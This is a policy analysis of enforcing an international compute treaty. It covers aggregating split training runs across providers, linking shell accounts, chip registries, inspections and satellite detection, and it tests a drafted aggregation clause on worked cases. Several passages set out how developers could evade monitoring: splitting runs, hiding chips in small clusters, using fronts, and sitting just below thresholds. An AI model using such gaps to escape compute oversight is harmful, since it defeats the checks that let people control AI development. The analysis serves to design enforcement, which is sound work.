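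Amounts just below the threshold are weak evidence of that purpose. A shop may deposit $9,500 a day because that is what it takes in. The regulator of American credit unions said in October 2025 guidance that a transaction near $10,000 doesn't by itself require a suspicious activity report (NCUA, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* recounts that a senior Treasury official called the time and money spent on reporting legitimate businesses for structuring inefficient and unnecessary. This judgement suggests that banks had been filing many reports of little use, though it isn't a measured error rate.

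The bank's rule applies only when the bank "has knowledge", which gives it little reason to find out more. A compute treaty should be stricter and require compute providers to add up all jobs that they know belong to one customer or could link to that customer through ordinary checks.

The treaty has less need for a structuring offence, because it can limit the total compute used to train a model. A developer that exceeds the limit breaks the rule whether or not it meant to evade anything. Intent would matter more for reporting duties, because a customer who spreads small jobs over several providers to stay out of their reports may never exceed the ban threshold. An offence modelled on the American one would cover that customer.

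### Who adds up across providers

A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's compute use across its own data centres. Its records don't show what the customer rents from other providers, which Ansari lists as the main limitation of using billing data.

Heim and colleagues think the threshold will deter much of this splitting. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is slightly above the compute used for today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it. But a developer that wants to exceed the limit by 20 percent needs only two providers.

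Someone therefore has to combine the providers' figures. A central body, such as the treaty's agency, could do this if each provider sent it the customer's identity, the chips and hours used, the dates and the amount of outside traffic.

The agency needs to know which entries refer to the same customer, but it doesn't need the customer's name. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing legal names with identifiers. All providers must use the same identifier for the same customer, so a single office should check each large customer once and issue its identifier. The agency would add up the figures by identifier and ask for the name only when a total warranted an investigation. Identifiers would protect small customers better than large ones, because few companies rent 50,000 chips at a time and people in the industry could probably guess which one it was.

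Another option is to require the customer to report the total and name every provider it uses. This requires few resources, and only the customer knows which jobs contribute to which model. But a dishonest customer could leave a provider out.

The best arrangement combines the customer's report with the central count. A developer would declare the whole run to the agency and receive a number for it, as it would for a run in several countries. A provider would ask for this number before letting a training job grow beyond a set size, and would report the job's chip-hours under that number. If the developer hadn't listed that provider in its declaration, the agency would notice at once. A customer who claimed not to be training would need no number, but the provider would check the claim against its power and traffic readings.

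The reporting threshold should apply to a customer's running total at a provider, not to its monthly use. If a provider reports a customer only after 10^22 FLOP in a month, it could supply almost 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP a year to that customer without reporting anything, and nine such providers could together exceed a ban set at 10^24 FLOP. If the 10^22 FLOP threshold applied to everything the customer had ever used at that provider, the customer would need more than a hundred providers to exceed the ban unreported.

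Many of the largest developers own their data centres or have close ties to a single provider, so there may be no independent company to do the reporting. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's own AI division as a customer, so that the company couldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. They also note that such a company has a strong incentive to report falsely, and they recommend whistleblower protections and, if necessary, direct inspections.

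### Shell customers and linked accounts

All of these schemes fail if one developer can appear as several unrelated customers. Providers collect names, documents and bank details, but customers can falsify many of them, and AI tools have made convincing fake documents easier to produce. A shell company doesn't need forged papers, because it is a real company with a real bank account that acts for someone else.

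Banks apply "enhanced due diligence" to high-risk customers, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the people who ultimately own or control a company. Heim and colleagues think that compute providers could do the same because so few customers rent enough chips to train an advanced model. This is a fair argument at 10^26 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP there are many more customers, and fully investigating each one would cost too much. Providers could start by investigating new companies that rent many chips and have no visible business.

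Providers can also look for connections between accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each. Anthropic connected them through signs such as shared payment methods, shared internet addresses and synchronised timing.

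The case shows that a provider can attribute thousands of accounts to one effort even if none of them gave a true identity. Companies that rent out chips have the same kinds of evidence about payment, addresses and timing. But Anthropic sells answers from its own model, so it can also examine what customers ask, which a company that rents out chips normally can't. Much of the collection had also happened before Anthropic identified it, whereas enforcing a ban on training requires linking the accounts before the run is finished.

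Counting computation would have done little to reveal this distillation. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and came from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, generating 16 million of them would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 percent of a 10^24 limit.

Scher and Thiergart describe a different check, "compute accounting", which doesn't require knowing who the customers are. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Because this covers the whole data centre, it works even if all the customers are fronts for one developer.

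Ruling out a small hidden training run requires precise accounting. A data centre with 20,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed performs about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, the operator has to account for all but 0.4 percent of that work, which classifiers with error rates of 1 to 3 percent can't do alone. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the operator could leave up to 40 percent of the work unexplained, which is a realistic target.

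### Privacy and trade secrets

Individual privacy is the smaller problem, because European data protection law mainly protects people and almost all customers renting chips on this scale are companies. Providers would still need a legal basis to use billing and maintenance data for a new purpose, and would have to state it in their terms of service.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. A rival that knew how many chips a laboratory rents, and when it starts and stops, could work out how large its next model is and when to expect it. Several large providers develop AI models themselves, so if providers sent records directly to one another, some laboratories' records would go to their competitors. Heim and colleagues also warn that such exchanges may raise antitrust problems. These risks are a strong reason to have a separate agency add up the records. The agency would only need to tell each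 provider to continue, pause or ask for more information, so the provider would never have to learn what a customer rents elsewhere.

Governments also worry about each other's access to data. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work when directed, and American surveillance orders that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. A European laboratory that rents chips from an American provider may therefore object to a report that goes to Washington. For allies, Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider report to the government of the customer's home country. That wouldn't satisfy rivals in a treaty, because a government could protect its own companies by withholding the figures. An international agency should instead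 receive the totals directly, with codes in place of names.

Provider reporting also works badly if only some countries require it. Customers could move their work to a country with looser rules, and its providers would gain business. Heim and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards for national rules on money laundering, as a model for avoiding this.

### American rules on identifying customers

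In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained very large models. The proposal did not cover domestic customers, although Heim and colleagues argued that domestic developers could pose similar risks.

The department hadn't issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order that remained in place, but the department issued no final rule in 2025.

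U.S. export controls apply to chips that cross a border, but a foreign company can avoid them by using chips in another country over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such remote use under export control law.

The BIS rule on remote access, issued later in 2026, applies to the chips rather than the cloud service. Exporters and data centres must identify the customers, but the rule is based on nationality and the amount of capacity supplied, so it doesn't require them to check whether several customers are training the same model.

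Its limit of about 760 H100s is also too high for a strict treaty. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in 39 days. A treaty using this approach would need a much lower limit, applied to a customer's total rentals across all data centres.

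## Checking the totals and acting on a split

A treaty's agency can compare the computing that a state declares with the computing that its registered chips could have done. A large surplus may mean that someone has left out a training run, or part of one. The comparison starts by applying the hardware estimate for a single training run to all of the state's chips:

total operations = registered chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

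Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips reach on average. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation would perform this much in a year:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

The agency then subtracts every use the state has declared, including training runs and chatbots. Scher and Thiergart propose the same kind of accounting for individual data centres.

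### Errors in a national total

If the meters in this state read 1 percent too low, they miss 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a limit of 10^25 would allow for a whole model, and about twelve times the 10^24 limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Other small errors have similar effects:

| Error | Unexplained FLOP in a year | Runs of 10^24 FLOP that would fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The registry omits 500 chips | 6.2 × 10^24 | 6 |
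| Meters read 1 percent low | 1.25 × 10^25 | 12 |
| Utilisation was 42 percent, not 40 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 62 |

Utilisation is the hardest factor to establish because it changes with every job, whereas inspectors can count chips and look up their rated speed. Recomputing results also widens the gap between declared and performed operations. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, recomputation brings a run declared at 10^25 FLOP to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the difference alone is five times the draft's limit.

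Power readings are a weak substitute for counting operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on Nvidia A100 chips that power readings could leave room for hidden work equal to 116 percent of a machine's declared capacity. Under the tightest restrictions, which include re-running the declared work, they could still leave room for 5.9 percent.

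Errors partly cancel out when the agency adds up many sites. If 100 equal data centres each have an independent error of 1 percent, the error in their total is typically about 0.1 percent. For the example state, that is still 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Errors that all sites share, such as a wrong allowance for recomputed results, don't cancel out.

Meters built into the chips could count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If companies started now, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

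The agency can learn more by checking one site at a time. A data centre with 1,000 H100s performs about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP a year, so a 1 percent error is 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP. The agency could be fairly sure that this site hadn't hidden a whole run of 10^24 FLOP. But the site could have hidden an eighth of one, and so could each of the state's other 99 sites. Clearing every site separately therefore doesn't rule out a split run.

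A national total is still useful for finding large gaps. If the example state declares only 9 × 10^26 FLOP, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP is missing, which is 28 times the metering error. The agency would have good reason to ask for an explanation, but it wouldn't know whether the missing work was one huge run, hundreds of small ones or a chatbot that someone forgot to declare.

### Checking a particular run

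To clear a particular run, inspectors need a record they can test. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, the developer keeps a log with regular checkpoints, the training data, the settings and the random numbers the run started from. Inspectors choose a few stretches between checkpoints and repeat the computation in a data centre that both sides trust. If the log is accurate, each result should match the next checkpoint. The data centre only has to report whether the results match, so in principle the developer's code and weights stay secret.

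Inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. Suppose a log has 1,000 stretches and 5 percent of them are false. Checking 60 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

For a run of 10^24 FLOP, this takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 42 hours on 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

When inspectors suspect a split, the first stretch of training is the most important to check. A developer may claim that a model started from random weights when it actually continued from another run's checkpoint. Re-running the first stretch from the declared starting point would then produce different weights from those the developer recorded. A random sample of 60 stretches would include the first one only 6 percent of the time, so inspectors should always re-run it.

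Network logs are another kind of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes logging all data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare the log with the declared work. This could help confirm that two clusters worked separately, but only if inspectors know about both. The method doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

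Governments can't yet rely on such checks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computation, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that rival governments both trust. The paper also assumes that training across distant sites will become efficient, so verification would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

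Until then, inspectors could read the code on site. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often make up for missing technology, but few governments would want a rival's inspectors to read the code of their best models.

### What fails first as thresholds fall

All of these checks start from chips that the agency knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems:

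- preventing monitored facilities from breaking the rules;
- bringing all new chips into monitored facilities;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They expect the first two to remain manageable as thresholds fall. If monitoring fails at a known facility, the authorities can cut its power. New chips come through a narrow supply chain. ASML makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Governments could track that production or, in the worst case, stop it. Neither solution depends much on how small a cluster the treaty regulates.

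Finding hidden chips does depend on it, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search becomes unmanageable first. Satellites can reliably identify data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. Smaller ones are far more numerous and hard to tell from ordinary buildings. The table combines their findings with the time each size of cluster needs to perform 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. The counts include data centres that have no AI chips.

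| H100-equivalents | Power | Data centres worldwide with at least this power | Detection by satellite | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | reliable above this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | between the other two rows | much harder | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | infeasible | 293 days |

Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, clusters that satellites can't reliably find could complete an illegal training run within weeks. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would need eight years to exceed it, and satellites would be much more useful.

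The satellite figure comes from one open-source study, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figures are for facilities that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealment could work even for clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

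Sales records help trace chips that satellites can't find. According to Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

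If those million chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP a year, ten times the example state's total. None of it would appear in any reconciliation. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent of the chips.

Once governments track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, so they only have to find the chips that existed when tracking began. Governments should therefore start tracking production as early as possible, even before they agree on a limit for training. They can't count on the hidden chips wearing out soon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that in one American fleet of 1,056 AI chips, operators replaced only about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware failures.

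### Registries, inspections and whistleblowers

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to register the location, type, number and connections of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers where they exist. States must update the register at least every 90 days. They must also announce transfers 14 days in advance and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. With these rules, the agency can check a state's stock much as a warehouse does:

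opening stock + deliveries − transfers out − certified destruction = closing stock

With serial numbers, the agency could trace a mismatch to particular chips, which would avoid much of the trouble governments have with chemical trade figures.

Someone still has to check that the chips are at the locations listed in the register. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods of doing this for American export controls and note that these could also support an international agreement. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive and intrusive, and so would use inspections mainly for high-risk cases. Inspectors should test that a sample of machines works, since a serial number on a label is weak evidence that the chips are there.

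A cheaper method is to request a random sample of chips. The agency picks serial numbers at random from the register, and the owners have 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. Suppose 1,000 of a state's 100,000 chips are missing. A request for 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the agency would have to request about 3,000 chips to raise it to 95 percent again. Random requests therefore work well against large diversions but can miss a diversion of 100 chips, which could still perform 10^24 FLOP in under ten months.

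Chips can also help prove their location by answering signals from servers at known places. The delay before a chip's reply arrives limits how far the chip can be from the server. Avellar and Grunewald cite cost estimates of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in storage.

All of these checks begin with declared chips, but nuclear inspectors learned the danger of relying on declarations alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency originally concentrated on declared facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency then began to use a wider range of information about each country.

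People are an especially valuable source of information about split runs. An inspector who finds two clusters may not know that they trained the same model, but the engineers who connected them do. MIRI argues that secretly training an advanced model on small unregistered clusters would take tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so the true figure could be much lower.

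To make reporting safer, the draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and treats retaliation as a violation of the treaty. Scher and colleagues considered adding financial rewards, but warn that other governments may see them as payments for betraying one's country.

A tip is of little use if inspectors can't follow it up. Under the draft, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, and each state can face up to 20 such "challenge inspections" a year. But the Executive Council has to approve each one, so the United States and China could veto inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against it. A compute treaty should copy that rule if the two countries will accept it.

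### Purpose or result

After finding two connected jobs, the agency has to decide whether they count as one training run. An anti-avoidance clause can make this depend on why someone divided the work or on what the work produced. The American ban on structuring cash deposits depends on purpose, while the European rule that combines merger deals within two years depends on the result.

The anti-avoidance rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues mostly depend on the purpose of an act. Its rules on chips forbid acts meant "to defeat monitoring" or "to evade" registration. The draft has no anti-avoidance clause for training runs. It defines a run as "any computational process" that optimises a model's parameters, which could cover a series of jobs, but it doesn't specify when two jobs belong to the same process.

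Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, likes the model, and adds another 6 × 10^23 five months later. It never planned a larger run, so it passes a purpose test, but it fails a result test because the total of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the limit. The model is just as capable whether or not the laboratory planned the total, so a ban should depend on the result. Purpose is also hard to prove, because the evidence is in people's emails and memories, often in a country whose government is unwilling to help.

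A result test has a different weakness because drafters have to define the result in advance. A clause that covers only jobs contributing to the same weights misses distillation, and someone may later invent another way to pass on a model's abilities. A purpose test can cover methods the drafters didn't foresee. The treaty could therefore use a result test as the main rule and add a purpose test for arrangements that comply with the wording but exist mainly to produce a banned model.

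### Who has to prove what

The draft already puts much of the burden on the people who want to use the chips. A run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the agency can refuse if it doesn't get enough access to the data. If the agency can't verify what a registered cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off.

The draft also requires the agency to presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. This spares the agency from proving intent, but it applies only after the agency has established a violation, so it doesn't help the agency decide whether two lawful-looking jobs were one illegal run.

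If the agency had to prove every link between two jobs, it would seldom succeed, because the developer holds most of the evidence. But acting on suspicion alone would harm many honest developers. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pairs of jobs are split runs, and a test flags 95 percent of them and 3 percent of the rest. It would flag about 39 pairs, and about 30 of those would not be split runs.

A rebuttable presumption that jobs belong to one training run is a reasonable compromise. If the agency showed at least two independent links between the jobs, such as a common starting checkpoint, a common owner or regular data traffic, the developer would have to show that they were separate. Two universities that fine-tune the same public model would have only one link, so the presumption wouldn't apply. Similar classifier results for two jobs shouldn't count as a link, since unrelated training jobs often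 look alike.

The developer needs a practical way to rebut the presumption. It could let inspectors re-run the first stretch of the later job and a sample of that job's other stretches. Results that match the log would be strong evidence that the later job used nothing from the earlier one. The developer could also show that network limits made cooperation between the jobs impossible.

Training should stop while the agency decides. As with a revised declaration, the developer loses time but no work. If 1,000 H100s sit idle for five days at $2 an hour each, the cost is $240,000. If the agency turns out to be wrong, it could reimburse the developer, which would also discourage it from using the presumption carelessly.

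### Advance rulings

Honest developers would rather know whether their training runs will be counted together before they buy computing time. Many tax authorities give companies binding rulings on planned transactions, and the agency under a compute treaty could do the same for planned training. Under the draft, the agency already answers questions about which research it restricts, and it could extend that service to how it adds up training runs.

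Suppose three universities each plan to train a separate model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and want to share a synthetic dataset that took 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate. They ask whether sharing it makes their work a single run of 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP. It does not under a rule that counts the compute behind each model's weights. Each model's total is 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which includes the full dataset but not the other universities' training. A ruling confirming this would let them go ahead without worrying that an inspector would later add the three together.

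A ruling should bind the agency only if the developer has told the truth and keeps to the plan. It should also expire when the training limit changes. The agency would need a deadline for ruling, perhaps 30 days, but under a ban its silence shouldn't count as approval.

If the agency publishes its rulings without names, other developers can learn from them and similar cases will get similar answers. But a collection of rulings also shows exactly how close someone can come to the limit. To limit this risk, the agency could publish the principle behind each ruling and leave out the technical details.

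### Consequences

The draft's Article XI lets the Executive Council respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making a state give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending stronger action. It doesn't match these measures to particular violations. For split runs, a treaty could use the following scale:

| Finding | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Missing or late declarations, with the total below the limit | correct the record and check more often |
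| Total above the limit after an honest mistake | stop training and surrender the model |
| Deliberate split above the limit | the same, plus heavy fines and loss of the chips |
| A government organises or protects a split run | sanctions by other states |

The developer's purpose matters when responding to a split, even though the result decides whether there was a violation. Even an honest developer loses the model, because leaving it in use would defeat the ban. Article XI doesn't mention surrendering the model, so a treaty should require it explicitly.

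Penalties have to allow for the chance of escaping detection. If a developer expects to gain $100 million from an illegal model and has a one in four chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $400 million to deter it. A small company couldn't pay that, so national laws would also need personal penalties for the people responsible.

### Disputes between states

Under the draft, a state that suspects another of a violation sends it a question. The other state must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer isn't satisfactory, the matter goes to the Executive Council.

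Five days is quick for diplomacy, but in that time a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would perform 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well over the draft's limit. A formal question about a run in progress should therefore pause the run automatically. Each state should have a yearly cap on the pauses it can request, so that rivals don't use them to harass one another.

The Council is also poorly suited to judging its own members, because the United States or China could probably veto a finding against itself. Article XI provides no court or independent panel as an alternative.

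Most disputes about a split run include a technical question and a political one. The technical question is whether the jobs contributed to one model and how much computation they used. A standing panel of experts, with no members from the states in dispute, could answer it within days. The Council would then decide the political question of how to respond. Large states might refuse to let a panel bind them, but they could agree that it would report its findings to every member, even if a veto later blocked sanctions.

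The panel would be particularly important because the draft allows states to act on their own. As a last resort, a state with "credible evidence" of a serious violation may sabotage or bomb another state's AI facilities, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. But evidence that two jobs formed one run will often be circumstantial. A presumption may justify a five-day pause, but a treaty should rule out force based on a presumption alone.

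## Testing a draft clause on worked cases

Drafters can find many faults in an aggregation rule by testing it on hypothetical cases before anyone signs it. The clause below is a made-up example. It adds up the computation that helped produce a given set of weights, and it includes some loose phrases, as first drafts often do.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. No one may train a model whose total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.
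> 2. A model's total is all the computation that produced its weights, including any weights it started from, no matter who did the work, where or when. Each computation counts once.
> 3. The total includes the computation used to generate private training data and reinforcement learning answers, even those the developer discarded. If the model's own training exceeds 10^24 FLOP, the total also includes the training of any other model that generated them.
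> 4. Training runs that share weights, gradients, generated answers or data count as one run.
> 5. If someone unconnected with a model's earlier developers adds 10^23 FLOP or less, the addition does not count until all such additions to the model together exceed 10^24 FLOP. After that, they all count.
> 6. A developer must declare any training run above 10^23 FLOP before it starts. A compute provider must report to the agency once it has supplied more than 10^23 FLOP for training.
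> 7. If a developer can only estimate a total, the top of the estimated range counts.
> 8. If someone arranges training mainly to avoid the limit, the agency may add together whatever the arrangement separates.
> 9. Whoever takes a model past the limit is responsible, and so is anyone on whose behalf they acted.

Some of this wording has precedents. Paragraph 9 is based on the same idea as the European Commission's treatment of later training "on behalf of the provider" as part of the provider's own model. The purpose test in paragraph 8 resembles one in Britain's Procurement Act 2023. According to the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Contract Splitting*, public bodies under that act should not subdivide a purchase "for the purpose of reducing the total value" below a threshold.

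### One model in five parts

Suppose a developer trains one model at two sites in months 1 to 5, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP at one site and 3 × 10^24 at the other. In months 9 to 12, a 60-percent-owned subsidiary continues training from the checkpoint, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then hires a contractor that works through its own cloud account. In months 15 to 17, the contractor has the model generate practice problems, using 1 × 10^24 FLOP. In months 18 to 20, the contractor trains the model on those problems by reinforcement learning, using 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

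The table adds one rule at a time. Amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is 10.

| Rule added | Work it brings in | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: each run at each site counts alone | larger site | 4 | 4 |
| Sites training the same weights count together | smaller site | 3 | 7 |
| Later training counts, including a subsidiary's | subsidiary | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Training by contractors counts | reinforcement learning | 1.5 | **11** |
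| Generating private data counts | practice problems | 1 | **12** |

The total is 20 percent over the limit when the contractor's work is counted. A rule that covered only the corporate group would leave that work out, and the total would be 9.5 × 10^24, which is 5 percent under the limit.

The contractor generates the data before training, but the data counts toward the model only when the model trains on it. The total therefore jumps from 9.5 to 10.5 × 10^24 at the start of month 18, and the violation begins with the first training step. If the data didn't count, the contractor could train until the end of that month before passing the limit. The agency has to know about the data in advance to prevent the violation, so paragraph 6 should require each declaration to list the data a run will use as well as its starting checkpoint.

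A calendar-year window would miss the violation. If month 1 is January, the first year's total is 9.5 × 10^24 and the second year's is 2.5 × 10^24. If month 1 is July, no year's total exceeds 7 × 10^24. The highest total in any rolling 12-month window is also 9.5 × 10^24.

The subsidiary's ownership does not affect the total, which is useful because owners can rearrange their shares. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes how the British construction company Beazer set out to acquire the American company Koppers in 1987. Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares, just below the $15 million threshold at the time, and formed a partnership with two financial institutions in which no partner held 50 percent. The US Justice Department obtained consent judgments against investors in a similar arrangement under Rule 801.90, an anti-avoidance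 rule for mergers. In the invented case, if the developer cut its stake from 60 to 45 percent, the model's total would still be 12 × 10^24.

Existing wordings give different results on the same facts:

- Under California's SB 53, the total is 11 × 10^24, or 12 if generating data is a "material modification".
- California's vetoed SB 1047 had a gap that Pistillo and Villalobos point out. It apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the main threshold. With that wording and a limit of 10^25, the total would stay at 7 × 10^24, because the starting model is below the limit.
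- Under the EU guidelines, the subsidiary has added 36 percent of the original compute, so it passes the one-third test and becomes a provider even if it acted independently. If it had added 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5, it would have stayed below a third.

The European 30 percent margin of error could also hide the violation, because a developer could report 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP for this model in good faith. Paragraph 7 uses the top of the error range instead, which is 12.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

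Under paragraph 9, the contractor and the developer are both responsible. The contractor might argue that it was modifying the model on its own account. The European Commission decides such questions case by case and considers control over the weights an important factor. A contractor that hands the weights back and keeps no copy is clearly working for its client.

### A university and an open model

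A university takes an openly released model trained with 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^23. At 40 percent of rated speed and $2 per H100-hour, the addition costs about $420,000, which makes it a serious research project but a small one by industry standards. The total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, 1 percent over the limit. Paragraph 5 exempts additions only up to 10^23, so the clause makes the university's work illegal.

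It probably shouldn't, because the university has added only about 3 percent to the model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it takes 14.4 percent more compute to reduce a language model's prediction error by 2 percent, which they treat as the smallest detectable improvement. By the same formula, 3 percent more compute reduces the error by less than half a percent.

They suggest ignoring fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, in one step or in total. For this model, that would allow another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. They proposed the figure for an American reporting requirement, and it is lenient for a ban. They also cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute, so a small addition isn't always harmless.

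A better correction is to replace "10^23" in paragraph 5 with "5 × 10^23" and keep the overall cap of 10^24. The university could then go ahead, but would have to add its work to the model's training record so that the agency could test the result. Three additions of this size would fit under the cap, and a fourth would make all of them count.

With the exemption, a model could lawfully reach 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Negotiators who want 10^25 to be an absolute ceiling should set the limit in paragraph 1 at 9 × 10^24.

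### A provider with 2,000 tenants

A compute provider has 2,000 unrelated tenants, each of which trains its own model with 10^22 FLOP. Together they use 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the limit, but each model uses only a thousandth of the limit. Paragraph 2 correctly counts the models separately, so nobody breaks the limit.

The reporting duty in paragraph 6 is drafted less carefully. It applies once a provider has supplied more than 10^23 FLOP "for training", but it does not specify to whom. Read literally, the duty requires this provider to report as soon as its tenants' combined use exceeds that amount, which is what ten of them need. The agency would learn from the report only that the provider is large.

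The paragraph should read "supplied more than 10^23 FLOP for training **to any one customer**". It should also count accounts as one customer if ordinary checks would link them. The 2,000 tenants would then trigger no reports. If 11 of them turned out to be fronts for one developer, their combined 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would trigger a report. The agency would still have to add up each customer's totals across providers.

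### Two buyers of one dataset

A data company sells a synthetic dataset to two firms that have no other connection. Generating the dataset took 5 × 10^23 FLOP, using a model that took 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. One firm trains its model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 5 × 10^24. Including the dataset and the model behind it, the totals are 6.7 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24, and both are lawful.

But paragraph 4 combines training runs that "share" data, so it counts the two firms' runs as a single illegal run of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. This is plainly wrong, because neither model benefits from the other's training.

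Deleting "or data" wouldn't be enough, because two strangers who fine-tune the same open model also "share weights". The paragraph should instead read: "A training run counts toward a model's total only if its results went into that model's weights, or into data that counts under paragraph 3." This wording still connects the developer's two sites in the combined case, because both sites' results went into the same weights.

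An English court made a similar distinction for solar farms. Farms above 50 megawatts needed national approval, and developers often proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts. According to Local Government Lawyer, Durham County Council approved one of that size in 2020, and related companies later proposed another. The judge in *Durham & Hartlepool v Secretary of State for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities* (Chamberlain, 2023) decided that the new farm was a separate generating station, not an extension of the old one. Wood (2023), a planning lawyer, explains that the farms were to share a cable for efficiency, not because their generating capacity was interconnected.

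The ruling supports keeping the two buyers separate. It also shows the danger of leaving the courts to define "one project", since related companies could build almost 100 megawatts in two parts without national approval.

Paragraph 3 counts "private" data, and the European Commission counts synthetic data that is "not publicly accessible". It is unclear whether either phrase covers a dataset that anyone can buy. The clause should define public data as data that anyone can download for free, and require data sellers to state how much computation they used to produce their data.

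### Clustering below legal thresholds

Once a treaty is in force, the agency can check the pattern of declarations for signs of faults in the clause. In merger law, for example, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40 percent more American mergers than expected just below the values that trigger antitrust review (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*).

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021). The data cover 2001 to 2019, and the cluster moved each year as the threshold rose. It didn't appear among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt from the notification programme. Whenever a compute limit falls, an agency could run the same check to see whether the cluster moves with it, which would mean developers are planning around the limit.

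These deals also tended to have terms that left more room to choose a value, such as payments that depended on later results. Estimates of training compute leave similar room for choice.

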